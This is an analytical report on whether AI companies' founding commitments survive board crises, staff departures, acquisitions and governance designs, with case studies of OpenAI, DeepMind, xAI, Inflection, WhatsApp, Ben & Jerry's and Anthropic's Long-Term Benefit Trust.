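The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November and agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman did not get a seat until March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing the affair. Three more directors joined with him.

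### Legal power without practical control

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to fire Altman. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale's review concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman pointed out in court that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, so every step was formally its decision. But California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* recounts that he had earlier said on a podcast that the board's legal ability to fire him had not quite worked "in practice", which he called a governance failure.

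The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they could not stop its staff from doing the same work elsewhere, because California law does not generally enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft had computing power, a licence to OpenAI's technology and a reason to hire everyone. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have kept control of a company with few staff left, while he and most of the researchers continued their work at an ordinary corporation with no duty to humanity. Even a director who distrusted Altman could reasonably prefer to have him back under a charity's supervision.

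In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a business. The employees cited the remark as evidence that the board was unfit to oversee OpenAI. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

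Employees with very different motives had reason to sign the letter, so the signatures of 97 percent of the staff don't show that they had stopped caring about the mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected the alternative to be a mass move to Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. Someone who cared only about the value of her shares would have signed too.

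Many people blame the crisis on poor preparation. They think a nonprofit board can control an AI company, but that this one made elementary mistakes. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Taylor said they had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The directors had no good reason to be unprepared, because Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

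The directors also had more evidence than they published. In a 2023 memo to the board, Sutskever had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that the firing had no single cause, and that the directors were concerned about Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Yet in November 2023 she worked for his return. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, and Murati, as interim chief executive, had publicly agreed with it, far fewer employees might have signed the letter demanding his reinstatement.

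Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so quickly and completely. It does not explain everything, because Microsoft could have made employees the same job offers even if the board had prepared well, and the share sale would have been just as attractive. A future board that wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive would need to persuade employees and major suppliers as well as win a vote.

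The crisis was also a less direct test of OpenAI's safety commitments than many accounts suggest. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The committee overseeing the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released only a summary. McCauley's testimony partly reconciles WilmerHale's conclusion with the accounts that emphasize safety. She worried about whether the nonprofit could oversee the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The board had to be able to trust its chief executive's reports to enforce a safety commitment.

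The departures from OpenAI most likely to have changed its structure are those of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever from the board. Campbell was concerned that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Thirteen months later, the new board proposed to end nonprofit control. The board had a financial reason, and the old directors might have come to the same view, but they had just risked the company to assert the nonprofit's authority and would surely have been harder to persuade. The new board also made some improvements, including a whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a committee on the mission.

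### The resignations of 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after losing his board seat. He said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week and complained that safety had come second to products.

The resignations prompted OpenAI to dissolve their team that month. But insiders told Fortune that OpenAI had already been refusing the team computing power. If so, OpenAI had weakened its commitment before Leike left, and that was why he left. His departure then made it easier for OpenAI to close the team.

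Schulman's exit in August is harder to attribute to concerns about safety. He went to Anthropic to focus on alignment, but said that a lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman announced his sabbatical at the same time. Murati resigned in September, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, resigned hours later. *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a picture of OpenAI's four top executives, of whom only Altman was still at work.

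Murati resigned in the same week that the press reported that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control. She did not link the two. Her departure can hardly have caused the restructuring, which must have taken months to prepare, but it is unknown whether the plan contributed to her decision to leave. Her later testimony about Altman's conduct suggests she had earlier reasons.

### Selection through exit

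An organisation's commitment can weaken even if none of its members changes their mind. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 employees would refuse to break a certain promise and the other 60 would go along with breaking it. The company then makes decisions that worry the 40, and within a year half of them resign, along with a tenth of the others. That leaves 20 who would refuse and 54 who would not, so the share who would refuse has fallen from 40 to 27 percent. After another year at the same rates, it would be 17 percent.

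OpenAI's safety staff seems to have shrunk by nearly half by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He saw no coordinated walkout, just "people sort of individually giving up". The count is his own, and he was a critic of the company. By contrast, overall turnover at OpenAI was unusually low, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval but overall turnover is shockingly low*.

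OpenAI caused some of this selection. Campbell left at the end of 2024 after hearing that her team, AGI Readiness, would close. OpenAI offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. *Zwolniony z OpenAI Polak ostrzega* (Petryszyn, 2026) reports that another safety researcher, Tomasz Korbak, alleged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. If managers decide which jobs exist and who keeps them, those who remain will tend to agree with the managers.

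Hiring can matter more than resignations in a company that grows quickly. Suppose the invented company expands to 400 people and one in five recruits would refuse to break the promise. The proportion of staff who would refuse falls from 40 to 25 percent even if nobody resigns, and the first year's resignations would lower it further to 21 percent. OpenAI had about 770 employees during the 2023 crisis and about 4,500 in 2026, so at least five in six of its present staff arrived after Altman's return. If new recruits care more about safety than the old staff did, growth will strengthen the commitment. Nobody has published a survey that would settle whether OpenAI's growth has strengthened or weakened it.

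The events of 2026 complicate this argument. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). By mid-August the head of ethics and the chief futurist were leaving too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In the months that followed, OpenAI paused the training of its best models and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which were among the most cautious decisions in its history. A company under enough outside pressure may act carefully even after many of its careful people have left. Still, David Robinson, who was responsible for OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October, calling its culture broken and saying that AI companies were not cautious enough, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Kultura firmy jest zepsuta* (2026).

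### What leavers take with them

Many people who leave OpenAI take its founding commitments with them to a new employer or a company of their own. Anthropic is the largest example, and its record needs separate treatment. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, whose stated aims Siegler thought sounded a lot like OpenAI's original mission. If a promise to humanity matters more than the organisation that made it, it may not matter much where the people who keep it work.

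People who leave OpenAI can still influence it. At least nine former staff members, including Kokotajlo, signed the April 2025 open letter against the plan to end nonprofit control, according to Fortune. OpenAI dropped the plan within weeks, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter was one appeal among several, so its effect is uncertain, but its signatories could say in public what most employees could not. Former staff can also influence OpenAI by competing with it, as when Altman followed Anthropic in pledging to admit outside evaluators. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, returned in 2026 as a director of the Foundation.

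Even so, when founders take a commitment to another company, it no longer restrains the one they left. A new laboratory also adds a competitor to the race that OpenAI's Charter warned against. The founders of Anthropic may have done more good by leaving than by staying, but they made it less likely that OpenAI would be far enough ahead of other companies to slow down.

### The founders who stayed

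Altman and Brockman have led OpenAI since its first years, apart from five days in 2023 and Brockman's sabbatical. Under them, OpenAI created the capped-profit company, sold its models, and later removed the profit caps that Altman had praised to the US Senate. Most of the changes to OpenAI's structure therefore happened without a change of leader, so founding commitments may not survive even when the founders stay in charge.

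Selection may still have played a part, since the founders who disagreed with the company's direction had the most reason to leave. But Altman and Brockman also set that direction, and they may not have had to change their minds to do it, since they were only loosely attached to the nonprofit form in 2017. Brockman's influence has been growing again. In August 2026 a source told Axios that he was becoming more involved at every level of the company and building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

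OpenAI has spent almost no time under a leader who did not help found it. Since Altman took charge, only Murati and Shear have also held his job, for less than a week in total.

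## What happens to founding promises when a developer is bought or merged?

No company has bought OpenAI, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014, SpaceX took over xAI in 2026, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. A buyer usually did not make the founders' promises itself, so they can bind it only if someone wrote them into the terms of the purchase, or if a person who believes in them keeps enough power inside the new owner.

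### What DeepMind reportedly obtained from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about $650 million. Google offered money and computing power, and the founders negotiated conditions for the sale.

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published those conditions. 9to5Google summarises a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, which relied on a person familiar with the deal. The two companies reportedly signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". If the report is accurate, DeepMind had a firmer promise about AGI than OpenAI ever made. But the companies never said who sat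 on the board, and there is no public record of any decision it made.

The other condition people often mention is a ban on military use, and the evidence for it is slightly better. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reproduces an interview in which a journalist told Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 saying Google "wouldn't use your technology for military purposes". The journalist asked whether he had compromised, and Hassabis said he had not. He did not dispute that the contract existed, but that does not confirm it. Outsiders still don't know whether the ban was permanent or what counted as DeepMind's technology.

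Once Google owned DeepMind, the agreement was between a parent company and its subsidiary, and the two could agree to change it however well the founders had drafted it. The founders had the most reason to object, but they now worked for Google.

### From independence talks to a single laboratory

For years after the sale to Google, DeepMind's leaders asked for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported that they wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control powerful AI. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn something from its research, according to The Verge Today. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, according to Fudzilla (2021). An ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, was already a member, and DeepMind's chief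 operating officer was about to join. Any outside control of AGI that the founders obtained in 2014 therefore lasted at most seven years.

Hassabis has since argued that the loss mattered less than it seems. In a recent biography, which Turner quotes, he said he had wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that did not depend on anyone's goodwill. He came to believe that a safety oversight board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that founders who draw firm lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. So he decided to earn Google's trust and be involved when safety questions came up.

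Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, thinks Hassabis has this backwards. An executive with a say in decisions faces the same pressure in a crisis as a board member, but he also owns stock, likes his colleagues and identifies with the company. Turner also points out that Hassabis reached his view only after Google had refused the alternative. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 partly supports Hassabis's view, since a board with full legal power could not sustain its decision. Still, the weakness of boards is a poor reason to rely on one executive instead.

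In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", The Verge Today reported. Hassabis took charge of the combined group, which gave him more authority. But any condition attached to DeepMind's technology became much harder to apply, because people from both laboratories built Gemini, Google's main AI model, and the Brain researchers had never worked under the 2014 terms.

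### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its own promise in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Its AI principles listed "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons meant mainly to injure people or to help others do so, and surveillance that violated international norms. Unlike the 2014 conditions, these principles were made public, so anyone can read what Google promised. That autumn Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications.

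That same year, DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a separate pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance, six years and eight months after adopting them. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the basic one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He also argued that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies could no longer assume their values would win. Turner replies that a promise to weigh benefits against harms is not a principle, since people make commitments in advance so that they can't talk themselves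 out of them later. Turner is right about the wording, because a list of forbidden uses, unlike a promise to weigh benefits against harms, restricts a company even when it thinks the benefits are large. The geopolitical argument could justify dropping the list, but it doesn't support Hassabis's claim that nothing changed.

Google has turned down some military work since then. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg News mention an internal ethics review. The withdrawal is a modest example of Google keeping a commitment when doing so could lose it money.

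Two months later Google signed a much broader agreement for classified work, after more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. According to press reports quoted by Turner, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Google was one of eight companies that the Pentagon named in such agreements on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of close military ties at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as well.

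What Google's reviewers could know about each use helps reconcile the drone contest with the classified agreement. They could see that a drone swarm was a weapon. But under an agreement that allows any lawful purpose, they may never learn how the Pentagon uses the model, so they would have nothing to review.

Staff have kept protesting. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October and told Biddle that she objected to the company's contracts with both the US and Israeli governments (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had recently left or were about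 to leave.

On 12 November two unions asked a UK government committee to order a ballot on union recognition for about 1,000 staff. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and respected employees' right to decide (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that by 1 December a vote was approaching and the organisers wanted a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. If they win that right, a contract will again limit what DeepMind's staff do for armies. This time the contract would be with the staff, who could enforce it without the agreement of Google's managers.

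### The founders stayed and the condition went

Hassabis ran DeepMind for more than twelve years after selling it. On 5 August 2026 he gave up the title of chief executive and became DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Legg has also stayed. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, does not have the chief executive title and reports to Pichai (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The change had been under way for a year (Semafor, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Employees see it as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in California (Sen 2026, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*).

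DeepMind lost its limits on military use while Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated them, was still in charge. He seems to have changed his mind rather than lost an argument. At a staff meeting in January 2026, he said he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach to defence work and thought the company had a duty to work with elected governments, according to Claw Times, a minor site citing a recording. He may have won concessions that outsiders cannot see. Relying on a founder to protect a promise means relying on his future opinions, which he will form while working for the buyer.

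Dean left Google on the day Hassabis changed jobs, but no one has said publicly that he left because of the weapons pledge. He is starting a public benefit corporation, and said that outside a public company his team might make decisions against its purest financial interests. Google will invest in the new company and supply its computing power, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In the same report, Kavukcuoglu tells staff that the mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change". The mission statement remains, though the weapons pledge has been dropped and the founder no longer leads Google DeepMind.

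### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI. He said the new company would try to understand the true nature of the universe, and that a sufficiently curious AI would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting. No court could enforce these statements, but xAI also registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder noted that this legal form required xAI to publish a yearly report on its public impact.

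xAI was a benefit corporation for about fourteen months. It ended that status in May 2024 without an announcement, and the press found out only in August 2025, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It had never published an impact report. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI.

xAI had already given up its public benefit status when it combined with Musk's social network X in March 2025. SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. No buyer caused the loss of xAI's public purpose, since Musk controlled the company both when it adopted the benefit status and when it gave it up. If one shareholder dominates the vote on a company's certificate, that shareholder can remove a purpose written into it at any time.

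SpaceX is an ordinary for-profit corporation, so no clause obliges its directors to weigh a public benefit in decisions about AI. Government contracts, regulators and the law on honest disclosure to investors constrain it, as they would any listed company in its position. xAI's founding purpose now depends on Musk's beliefs, and few of his original colleagues remain to remind him of them. Half of the twelve founders had left by mid-February 2026, and in late March journalists reported that the last of Musk's eleven co-founders had gone.

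### Inflection

After leaving Google, Suleyman co-founded Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, another former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection was a public benefit corporation that built Pi, a chatbot meant to be kind and supportive. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Most of the other employees followed, according to the law firm Weil. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the whole deal at $650 million.

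Inflection still exists and sells AI to businesses. Its public-benefit commitment stayed with the company when the people left, and nobody broke the commitment or voted to remove it.

Protections for a company's mission usually apply when its shares change hands. If Inflection's certificate had required anyone who bought more than half of its shares to set up an independent ethics board, Microsoft would have had to accept that condition to buy a majority. But Microsoft didn't need to buy any shares. Employees could resign and sign individual contracts with Microsoft, and the licence was an ordinary commercial agreement that Inflection's directors could approve as they would any large sale. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider its public benefit when they answer a takeover bid, but Microsoft never made one. Inflection's investors had the power to sue but little reason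 to, because the payment gave them their money back and reportedly a modest profit.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's core team counted as a merger, and cleared it (*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*). The CMA reasoned that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's collective know-how by hiring the team, as Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?* explains. Regulators can evidently treat a group of employees as a business. But the CMA was assessing whether customers would have less choice, and it had no power to consider what would happen to Inflection's mission.

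A founder could close part of this gap by writing conditions into the licence, such as a ban on using the technology in weapons. The ban would cover the models that exist at the time of the deal, but not the better ones the same people later build for their new employer. At Microsoft, Suleyman has continued to argue for AI that stays under human control, and in November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may well be sincere, but Microsoft is free to overrule him.

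### WhatsApp and Ben & Jerry's

Two purchases outside AI involved unusually explicit promises. Jan Koum and Brian Acton, who founded the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009, disliked advertising and had published an essay on why they would never sell ads. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014, Koum told users that nothing would change for them and promised "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". He also said he would not have agreed to a partnership that compromised the company's principles on privacy.

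Facebook completed its purchase of WhatsApp in October 2014. In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its privacy policy to let it share users' phone numbers and other account details with Facebook. This ended the promise about data after 22 months, while both founders were still running WhatsApp. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million, less than 1 percent of the purchase price, because Facebook had said during the merger review that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services.

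The founders had some contractual protection against advertising. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that he could have claimed all his remaining stock at once if Facebook began to make money from WhatsApp without his consent. When he tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring the idea. Acton left in 2017, giving up about $850 million, and Koum left the next year. Because the clause was a promise to the founders and not to WhatsApp's users, it did nothing for users after the founders left. Yet advertisements arrived only in June 2025, nearly eleven years after the purchase, and Meta (formerly Facebook) kept them out of personal chats. Commercial caution probably explains the delay better than loyalty to Koum's promise, since users could easily switch to another messaging service. WhatsApp also strengthened privacy in one respect under its new owner, by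 adding end-to-end encryption to all messages in 2016.

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The founders had built the business around social causes, and the merger agreement set up a separate board to protect that social mission. The board had primary responsibility for the mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. Unilever could appoint only a minority of the board's members. The others chose their own successors, and the board could go to court if Unilever broke the agreement.

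The arrangement worked for two decades with little outside attention. Its hardest test came in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several US states responded by selling or restricting their investments in Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, a judge declined to block the sale, and the two sides settled in December.

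The relationship got worse after that. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking about Gaza, and it later accused Unilever of removing the chief executive over the brand's activism. Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the independence he had negotiated was gone. That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the agreement. Magnum introduced term limits for directors, which it described as good governance, and they disqualified the board's long-serving chair. The board has survived one change of owner, but it has lost some of the control over its membership that was the main source of its independence.

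### How long the promises lasted

The table counts from the completion of each purchase, except for xAI, which gave up its benefit status before any merger.

| Promise | What supported it | Founders at the time it failed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: an ethics board to control AGI | A reported contract | In charge of DeepMind | At most 7 years |
| DeepMind: no military use | A reported contract | In charge of DeepMind | Unclear, 12 years at most |
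| WhatsApp: no new sharing of data | Public statements | In charge of WhatsApp | 22 months |
| WhatsApp: no advertising | Public statements, and a clause in the founders' favour | Gone for seven years | Nearly 11 years, and longer in personal chats |
| Ben & Jerry's: independent social mission | A contract and a separate board | Employed, without control | 22 years until Unilever overrode the board, which still exists |
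| xAI: public benefit | The certificate of incorporation | Musk in control | 14 months, without a purchase |
| Inflection: public benefit | The certificate of incorporation | Moved to Microsoft | Never applied to Microsoft |

Keeping founders in charge does not seem to protect their promises much. Hassabis, Koum and Acton were all still in charge when promises they had made or negotiated failed, and Musk ended xAI's benefit status himself. A contract alone did little better at DeepMind, where no independent person is known to have had the right to enforce it. The promise that lasted longest, at Ben & Jerry's, combined a contract with a separate board that chose its own members and could sue. The board could not stop Unilever from selling the Israeli business, but it forced Unilever to defend its actions publicly in court.

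Ben & Jerry's promise may also have lasted because keeping it cost Unilever little. For most of those years the brand's activism probably helped to sell ice cream, and when it became expensive in 2021, Unilever overrode the board within a year. The owner of a company close to AGI would have far more to gain from getting rid of an independent board, and could afford better lawyers.

These are also only five companies, and they are well known largely because something went wrong. Journalists rarely report on a buyer that keeps its promises, so the true record could be considerably better than this one. Comparing promises at the same company is a little more reliable. WhatsApp had the same founders and owner throughout, yet its promise about data sharing failed in under two years, while its promise not to show advertisements held for almost eleven. Every user would have seen the advertisements,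 whereas Facebook could share data without most of them noticing.

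## Have Anthropic's trust and founder control kept its commitments in place?

Anthropic has two protections that the companies bought by larger ones mostly lacked. Its seven founders hold a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the company's directors. In 2026 Anthropic kept its limits on weapons and surveillance when the US government punished it for them, but dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its executives and board made both decisions, and no public record shows the trust ever overruling them.

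### A public purpose and a trust to protect it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which its founders registered in Delaware in 2021, just after leaving OpenAI. Its first certificate of incorporation committed it to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Later versions changed the ending to "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, has nearly the same words. The wording has lasted, but it gives a board almost as much discretion as OpenAI's mission does.

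Shareholders elect a public benefit corporation's directors and could choose people who neglect its purpose. To prevent this, the founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its designers, a Yale law professor and two lawyers who acted as outside counsel, explained the founders' thinking in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The founders thought laws and norms did not yet restrain AI companies as they restrain other powerful industries. They also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Someone who accepts this belief can defend almost any step that keeps Anthropic competitive, and the company has since relied on versions of this belief more than once.

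Anthropic's trust serves a purpose that mirrors the company's, whereas most trusts serve particular people. The trustees' main power is to elect directors. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the company must also warn them before certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trustees can request whatever information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data.

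### Who the trustees are

Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees, and they notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making appointments. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. She cannot veto trustees, but the founders learn of each choice while they can still argue against it.

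Of the first five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still serving in October 2026. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and the trust was slow to replace them. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee by October. The three trustees serving with Shah that month were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

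The current trustees are distinguished, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Turnover supports his view, since Christiano, the best-known safety researcher among the first trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. However, the trust's job is mainly to pick directors, and a former central banker may know more than an alignment researcher about staying independent under pressure. The lack of safety expertise would matter if directors gave conflicting accounts of whether a model was dangerous, because the trustees would need someone else to tell them who was right.

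### How the trust gained its majority

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three. A discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on the forum LessWrong quotes the deadline for the third as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The delay gave the founders time to see how the first trustees behaved before the trust could elect a majority of the board.

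According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. It filled the fourth seat in April with Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. In May another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's directors had therefore outnumbered the others for only about a month. Nothing suggests that anybody arranged this, but the right to elect a majority is of little use if the trustees leave a seat empty for that long.

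### Ways to change or override the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the powers without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them. The size of the majority required grows over time, on the theory that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

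Anthropic was slow to publish details of the trust's terms. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the certificate then in force also required at least 75 percent of the board to approve changes to those terms. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. But loops found no provision in the September 2026 certificate that lets shareholders override the trust, and inferred that this power must be set out in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. For the trust's first three years, outsiders therefore had little way to check whether stockholders could easily remove Anthropic's main safeguard.

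Some experts think the failsafe is the best part of the design. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch". They argue that guardians who can override investors and cannot be dismissed tend to start fights they lose, leaving the mission worse off. They cite the Ben & Jerry's boycott and the dismissal of Sam Altman as examples. Fried, a Harvard law professor who has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of these disputes, expects Anthropic's trustees to behave differently because they know investors can remove them. "They can't go too far," he told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*.

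That is a good argument that the trust will survive, but it is less reassuring about the mission. A trustee who backs down whenever investors strongly object will do so when keeping a commitment is expensive. Fried's prediction also dates from June, before Anthropic published its plan to give the founders a majority of the shareholder vote. If the failsafe counts votes in the same way as a general shareholder vote, no supermajority can form without the founders, so the failsafe can now be used only with their agreement.

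### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It divides votes and profits among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | No |
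| T (one share) | The trust | Election of four of the seven directors, one of them subject to further approval | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. One of the trust's four choices needs further approval, so the trust can fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders.

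The founders' majority no longer depends on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company between them and 50.1 percent of the vote. An ordinary founder has to keep shares to keep control, so the special share makes this pledge easier to honour. It also leaves the people with the most votes with a fairly small financial stake for a company this size. That is good for the mission if they remain committed to it, but if they lose interest, the other shareholders can do very little about it.

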